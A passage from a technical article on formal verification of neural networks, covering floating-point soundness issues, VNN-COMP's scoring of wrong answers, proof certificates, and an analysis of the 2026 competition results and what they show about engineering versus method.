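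Smaller errors are harder to catch. The example network in the first section has a maximum output of 2. If a bug gave an upper bound of 1.9, only about one random input in 40 would produce an output above it. In a network with hundreds of inputs, random samples rarely come near the worst case, so a false bound could go undetected through many more tests.

### How VNN-COMP treats wrong answers

With 10 points for a correct answer and −150 for a wrong one, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time.

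When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the reported counterexample. If it is valid, the tools that claimed a proof lose points. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, the proof counts as correct, so a false proof goes unpenalised when counterexamples are too hard to find. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, relies on this to some extent. It searches for the highest and lowest outputs and reports a proof if none that it finds violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

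Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, which could make a true property appear false. In the first section's network, $y \le 2$ holds for all inputs between −1 and 1. The input $(1.0001, 0)$ is just outside this range and gives $y = 2.0002$. With a large enough tolerance, the organisers would have had to accept both a proof of this property and a counterexample to it.

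In 2026, the organisers required inputs to satisfy the constraints exactly. They calculated the outputs with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a CPU. There are three possible results:

| Input | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| meets the constraints exactly | violates the property exactly | 10 points; tools that claimed a proof are wrong |
| meets the constraints exactly | misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 points; no penalty for tools that claimed a proof |
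| any other case | any other case | −150 points |

Two tools can therefore give contradictory answers and both score points. If the property is $y < 2.00005$, the input $(1, 0)$ gives $y = 2$, which is 0.00005 too small to violate it. A tool that reports this input as a counterexample gets 10 points, and so does a tool that proves the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output also contains rounding errors, so a borderline counterexample may pass in one environment and fail in another.

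In 2026, Agate had 955 wrong or unsupported answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN 1. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for output, which he has since fixed. The bug did not affect the bounds. The descriptions of the other three tools in Ladner and colleagues' report mention no fault. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN both use auto_LiRPA, so an error in that library would probably have affected both. The large difference between their counts suggests that NeuralSAT's problem came from its own code or from an older copy of the library.

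### Remedies and what they cost

Outward rounding required extra arithmetic and special GPU code in GPUPoly, and its guarantee depends on how the deployed network performs its calculations. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that developers state which implementations their proofs cover. They warn against simply verifying a slightly larger radius, because no fixed safety margin is large enough for every network.

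Another option is to change the network so that rounding errors disappear. Suppose every activation and every weight is a multiple of 1/16. Each exact sum of their products is then a multiple of 1/256. If the rounding error is always below 1/512, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 gives the exact result. The verifier and the network then agree, but the network must use these coarse values, and researchers have studied training such networks much less than training ordinary ones.

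Developers can also verify the program that runs a network instead of the network's mathematical description. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs containing parts of neural networks or whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and wrong ones on 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

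#### Proof certificates

A verifier can also output a certificate, which is a record of its proof that a separate program can check. For the network with contradictory splits from the α,β-CROWN section, the verifier has to show that no input gives both $z_1 \le 0$ and $z_2 \ge 0$. The certificate needs only the multipliers 5 and 1. The checker confirms that $5z_1 - z_2$ is at least 3 everywhere in the input box, whereas the two conditions together would make it at most 0. This check can use exact fractions and does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. If a bug in the verifier produces a false proof, a correct checker will reject it.

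The certificate for a full search needs an entry for every subproblem the verifier discards, and the checker must also confirm that the subproblems cover the whole region. The unclipped search on lsnc processed 142 million subproblems. Even at 100 bytes each, their records would take 14 GB. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) addresses the size of such proofs.

Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods work only with a particular verifier, so they cannot check most others. Even a valid certificate is usually a proof about real-number arithmetic and does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

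#### Machine-checked code

Developers can prove the verifier's code correct once instead of producing a certificate for every run. They would do this in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. For each bounding rule, they would prove that the returned limits contain every value the operation can produce. A proof for average pooling would have to cover every window width and step, so developers could not have completed it under the assumption in auto_LiRPA.

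Proving a verifier's code correct requires a new proof for each operation and often for each optimised version of it. Developers would also have to extend any theorem about real numbers to floating-point arithmetic. CORE-MATH, a library of mathematical functions with formally verified algorithms, provides some of the groundwork, but it has no square root, and some of its trigonometric functions use 128-bit arithmetic, which most software verifiers do not support. Manino and colleagues gave software verifiers explicit code from this and another library, but the verifiers' results hardly improved. For a GPU verifier, developers would also have to trust or verify PyTorch, the compiler and the GPU's matrix routines.

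## The 2026 verification competition: how much was engineering and how much was method

VNN-COMP tests many verifiers on the same problems, so its results are the broadest evidence on why the tools have improved. The competition grew out of a 2019 workshop and has taken place every year since 2020. The seventh edition, in July 2026, had 13 tools from 11 teams. The results can partly separate improvements in engineering (faster code, better use of GPUs and support for more kinds of network) from improvements in method (new mathematics that gives tighter bounds or a shorter search).

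### Machines, points and past winners

Each team chose one of three cloud machines that cost about the same. Ten tools ran on a machine with an A10G GPU and 32 virtual processor cores. The other three ran on a machine with 64 virtual cores and no GPU. No team chose the third machine, which has an older V100 GPU and only 8 cores.

The regular track, the main part of the competition, had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. An instance is one network with one property and a time limit. Each correct answer earned the usual 10 points, with no bonus for speed. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total.

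Every benchmark therefore counts equally, however many instances it has. The cersyve benchmark, which checks safety certificates for controllers, has 12 instances, each worth about 8 points of the final score. The sentence benchmark safenlp has 1,080 instances, each worth less than 0.1 points.

| Year | Winner | Winner's hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none declared | – |
| 2021–2024 | α,β-CROWN | GPU |
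| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | A10G GPU, 32 virtual cores |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | A10G GPU, 32 virtual cores |

These are the regular-track results for 2026, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

| Place | Tool | Score | Machine | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | GPU | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | GPU | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | GPU | 1,586 | 1,093 |
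| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | GPU | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | GPU | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | GPU | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | GPU | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | GPU | 632 | 1,045 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | CPU | 544 | 1,007 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | GPU | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | CPU | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | CPU | 204 | 355 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | GPU | 254 | 0 |

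PyRAT finished ahead of NeuralSAT only because of penalties for wrong answers. Without them, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck, which came second, was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the program while they directed it in plain language. They used Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8, and the work took two months. Bak described the process in a July 2026 blog post, and the code is public.

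Vibecheck mostly uses known methods. Wehbe and Bak list bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN's tuning of ReLU slopes. They add a GPU branch-and-bound solver, which they describe as "maybe new". The tool requires a Gurobi licence.

With these parts, Vibecheck solved 3,108 instances, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which had a team of nine in 2026. The two tools each proved 139 properties on the Tiny ImageNet benchmark. On CIFAR-100, Vibecheck proved 125 and α,β-CROWN proved 127. They were the only tools to prove anything on lsnc, the controller benchmark that can take millions of subproblems. Both solved all 80 of its instances, 68 of them with proofs.

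More than half of the 65-point difference between α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck comes from one traffic-sign recognition benchmark, whose networks use weights rounded to +1 or −1. No tool proved any property there. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22, which put Vibecheck 39 points behind. A tool can find counterexamples without computing bounds, so this part of the difference may have little to do with bound propagation.

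The organisers recorded no wrong answers for Vibecheck, despite the worry that AI-written code may contain bugs. The best evidence that its answers are correct comes from sat_relu, a set of 100 artificial networks that encode logic puzzles with known solutions. Vibecheck answered all 100 correctly. It also gave no false proof on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples. The absence of recorded errors on most other benchmarks is weaker evidence, because nobody knows all the correct answers.

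Vibecheck doesn't show what a beginner could do with the same assistant, because Bak is one of the competition's general chairs and has worked on the CPU verifier nnenum for years. At least 15 of the 24 benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, so Wehbe and Bak could test each new version of Vibecheck on problems very similar to those in the competition. An AI assistant is well suited to this kind of testing because it can run the tests, read the failures and change the code many times a day.

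Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum in 2026. It solved 1,378 instances, fewer than half of Vibecheck's total. The comparison can't separate engineering from method, because Vibecheck uses different analyses and a different search, runs on a GPU, and supports more kinds of network. On ACAS Xu, nnenum proved all 139 properties that Vibecheck proved.

### SuperSimple

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple to measure how far a basic pipeline can get. It first attacks the network with projected gradient descent. If that finds no counterexample, it computes CROWN bounds with auto_LiRPA. If those are too loose, it tries α-CROWN bounds, and if these also fail, it reports "unknown". It does not use branch and bound, and it ran on the machine without a GPU.

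SuperSimple solved 1,551 instances, about half of α,β-CROWN's 3,164. It found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to its 1,982. These eight benchmarks show where the difference arose:

| Benchmark | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples: SuperSimple | Counterexamples: α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| malbeware | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 |
| cora | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
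| dist_shift | 53 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| safenlp | 161 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| nn4sys | 26 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0 | 139 | 35 | 38 |

The overall count of counterexamples overstates SuperSimple's performance, because almost two thirds of them come from safenlp, where a standard attack finds every known counterexample. On the other benchmarks combined, SuperSimple found 345 and α,β-CROWN found 520. Some of that difference comes from benchmarks on which SuperSimple has no results.

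Kaulen also wanted to identify benchmarks that no longer distinguish good verifiers from basic ones. Malbeware, a set of malware classifiers, is clearly one, since SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 instances. On cora, a set of image classifiers, SuperSimple solved 147 instances and the best tools solved 152.

SuperSimple's zeros on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have several possible causes. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed both benchmarks and removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, so SuperSimple's first set of bounds was very unlikely to verify any of the rest. SuperSimple may have run out of time computing the second set. The competition's limit for CIFAR-100 instances was 100 seconds, while auto_LiRPA averaged 137 seconds on a CPU in LeCates and Wu's tests. With a GPU, SuperSimple might therefore have verified some instances using the same method.

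Hardware is a much less likely explanation on ACAS Xu and safenlp, because their networks are tiny. SuperSimple missed 85 proofs on ACAS Xu and 257 on safenlp, and most of those properties probably need a search. Together they account for 342 of the 1,438 proofs by which it trailed α,β-CROWN. For the rest, we can't tell from the results how much was due to the missing search and how much to the missing GPU.

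### Evidence for engineering

The top eight tools all ran on the GPU machine. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools, as in the previous year, combine bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. The comparison is fair to CPUs in one respect, because the machines cost the same and a team that chose the one without a GPU got twice as many processor cores and twice as much memory.

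But the ranking exaggerates the role of the GPU. NNV ran on the GPU machine and came fifth, although all but one of its analyses run on the CPU. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT ran on the CPU machine and came third, ahead of CORA and NNV, which ran on the GPU machine. PyRAT moved to the GPU machine in 2026 and came third again. The tools on the GPU machine in 2026 scored between 0 and 2344, so a GPU alone doesn't make a verifier competitive.

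Support for more networks had a larger effect than the ranking suggests. Bright, one of the JAX verifiers, supports so few kinds of network that it entered only 11 of the 24 benchmarks. Restricting the comparison to those 11 gives a different picture:

| Tool | Place overall | Score on Bright's 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1099.4 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1097.5 |
| Bright | 7 | 1000.4 |
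| PyRAT | 3 | 995.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 948.0 |

Bright did slightly better than PyRAT on the networks that Bright supports. PyRAT's overall lead of 813 points comes entirely from benchmarks that Bright did not enter. Much of the work needed to enter them is writing rules for more operations, although some, such as those in Transformers, also need good relaxations.

Bright is useful for another reason. It shares tuned slopes and split constraints with α,β-CROWN, and it ran on the same kind of machine. If the methods explained everything, the two tools should differ by about as much as α,β-CROWN gained from its later additions, namely cutting planes and clipping. Clip-and-Verify's experiments measured that gain inside a single program:

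| Benchmark | Proofs: β-CROWN | Proofs: β-CROWN plus cuts and clipping | Proofs in 2026: Bright | Proofs in 2026: α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 131 | 89 | 127 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 135 | 144 | 104 | 139 |

Cuts and clipping together added 12 and 9 proofs, while Bright, which is still under development, was 38 and 35 proofs behind. These numbers are only roughly comparable, because the conditions and the selection of images may have differed between the two sets of runs. Still, most of Bright's deficit probably comes from something other than those two methods, such as slower code, a different rule for choosing splits or less carefully chosen settings.

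Vibecheck's results support the same conclusion. It matched α,β-CROWN's 139 proofs on Tiny ImageNet, though its developers, Wehbe and Bak, mention neither cutting planes nor clipping. On lsnc, α,β-CROWN's developers had proven the same 40 properties with and without clipping. The other GPU tools may have lacked a search fast enough to process huge numbers of subproblems within that benchmark's time limit, which averages 27 seconds per instance.

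Vibecheck's support for the claim depends on whether its solver contains a new idea. If the solver is an efficient version of a known search, two people with an AI assistant nearly matched the best verifier through engineering alone. Otherwise, part of the credit belongs to method. Wehbe and Bak are unsure whether the solver is new, and the competition scores cannot show whether it is.

### Evidence for method

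Vibecheck combines known methods, so it depended on the researchers who invented them. With only the methods of 2018, a program with unlimited engineering effort could have used IBP, CROWN, zonotopes and searches based on linear or mixed-integer programming, but not the tuned slopes on Wehbe and Bak's list, which date from 2020. Their result is evidence that published methods are now sufficient for a top score and that good implementations of them have become quicker to produce, but not that the methods were unimportant.

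SuperSimple already has tuned slopes, so the proofs it missed suggest that search is the next essential part. A comparison with Agate supports this. Agate uses IBP, which gives the loosest bounds, but it splits the input region. On ACAS Xu it proved 85 properties, while SuperSimple proved 54 with much tighter bounds and no splits. Agate also had a GPU, though networks this small gain little from one unless the program bounds many subproblems together. On safenlp, whose networks have 30 inputs instead of five, splitting the inputs was less effective and the two tools were nearly tied at 162 and 161.

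Engineering cannot replace some methods. Without split constraints, a search on neuron signs can end without an answer, however fast the hardware. A faster program could in principle make up for the absence of cutting planes or clipping by processing more subproblems, but the speedup needed on hard problems can be very large. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, clipping removed up to 96% of the subproblems.

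The time saving is usually smaller. In the 2025 competition report, α,β-CROWN's developers wrote that clipping could cut running time on controller-stability problems by more than half, compared with 27% in their lsnc test.

The strongest evidence that method mattered comes from experiments that change one part of a program and leave the rest alone. In the tests of MN-BaB's new components and of cutting planes on oval22, the number of proofs rose by about a quarter to a third. GPUPoly is about 1,000 times faster than DeepPoly, but that speedup would not produce 1,000 times as many proofs, because each additional unstable neuron can double the size of the search.

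Many advances combine engineering and method, so crediting them entirely to hardware or entirely to mathematics would be arbitrary. Researchers developed several of the methods because older ones ran badly on GPUs. α-CROWN, for example, replaces a linear program with gradient steps that a GPU can run in batches. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* gives a similar reason for BICCOS, which is that the mixed-integer solvers used to generate earlier cuts scale poorly. Zhou and colleagues present clipping as a pair of GPU-accelerated procedures.

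### How tuning affects the comparison

A competition score also reflects how well a team configured its tool. Each team submits its own settings, which can differ between benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's team has a detailed configuration for ACAS Xu, and NNV's developers adapt their sequence of analyses to each benchmark, but NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. When α,β-CROWN beats NeuralSAT, some of the difference may come from its team's expert knowledge of particular benchmarks, which an ordinary user would not have.

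NeuralSAT also allows a rough comparison between years, because the 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code. It fell from second place in 2025 to fourth in 2026. It lost one place because Vibecheck entered and the other because of the penalties, so the fall does not show that the older tools improved. Scores can't show progress over time either, because a score of 100 means only that a tool was the best on a benchmark that year, whether it solved all the instances or a few.

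### How the choice of benchmarks affects it

The participants also vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track. A benchmark needs votes from at least half of them, and those with fewer votes go into an extended track. Teams have a reason to vote for benchmarks that their tools can run, which favours common kinds of network.

The extended track had six benchmarks in 2026, and only six tools scored points in it. α,β-CROWN got the full 600.0 points, Vibecheck 574.0 and PyRAT 478.0. Four of the benchmarks were available only in VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the property format that can describe several networks in one property. A tool that could not read this format could not score on those four, however good its bounds were.

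Tool developers also propose many of the benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's team proposed seven of the 24 in the regular track, some with collaborators. α,β-CROWN led PyRAT by an average of 38 points per benchmark on those seven, compared with 16 points on the rest. Developers naturally propose problems that their own methods address, and this team removed easy images from several of its benchmarks, which widens the gap to weaker tools. The choice of benchmarks did not help α,β-CROWN against Vibecheck, which scored 646.1 on the seven, compared with 643.9 for α,β-CROWN.

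Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark has a similar bias, because he selected its instances by α,β-CROWN's running time. α,β-CROWN had timed out on only 18 of the 60 instances, so another verifier could gain an advantage only on those 18. α,β-CROWN won this benchmark with 38 solved instances, ahead of Vibecheck with 33.

ACT, which came tenth overall, lowered the scores of nearly every leading tool by reporting proofs for all 200 properties in the Vision Transformer benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 123 and therefore got only 61.5 points there. ACT may have a much better analysis for Transformers, but it produced only 35 proofs on CIFAR-100, and Marabou's false proofs in 2023 followed the same pattern. The benchmark's proposers had removed images with known counterexamples, and no tool found a new one, so ACT's claims count as correct. Discarding them would raise α,β-CROWN's total by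 38.5 points and Vibecheck's by 34.7, but wouldn't change the order of the 13 tools.

The organisers hope to reduce tuning in future editions and to add benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year. They have also published their evaluation platform, which lets a team reproduce a competition run on its own server. Developers could use it to run a full set of benchmarks while turning off one part of a tool at a time. For Vibecheck, the most informative test would keep its bounds fixed and replace its GPU solver with a standard search.
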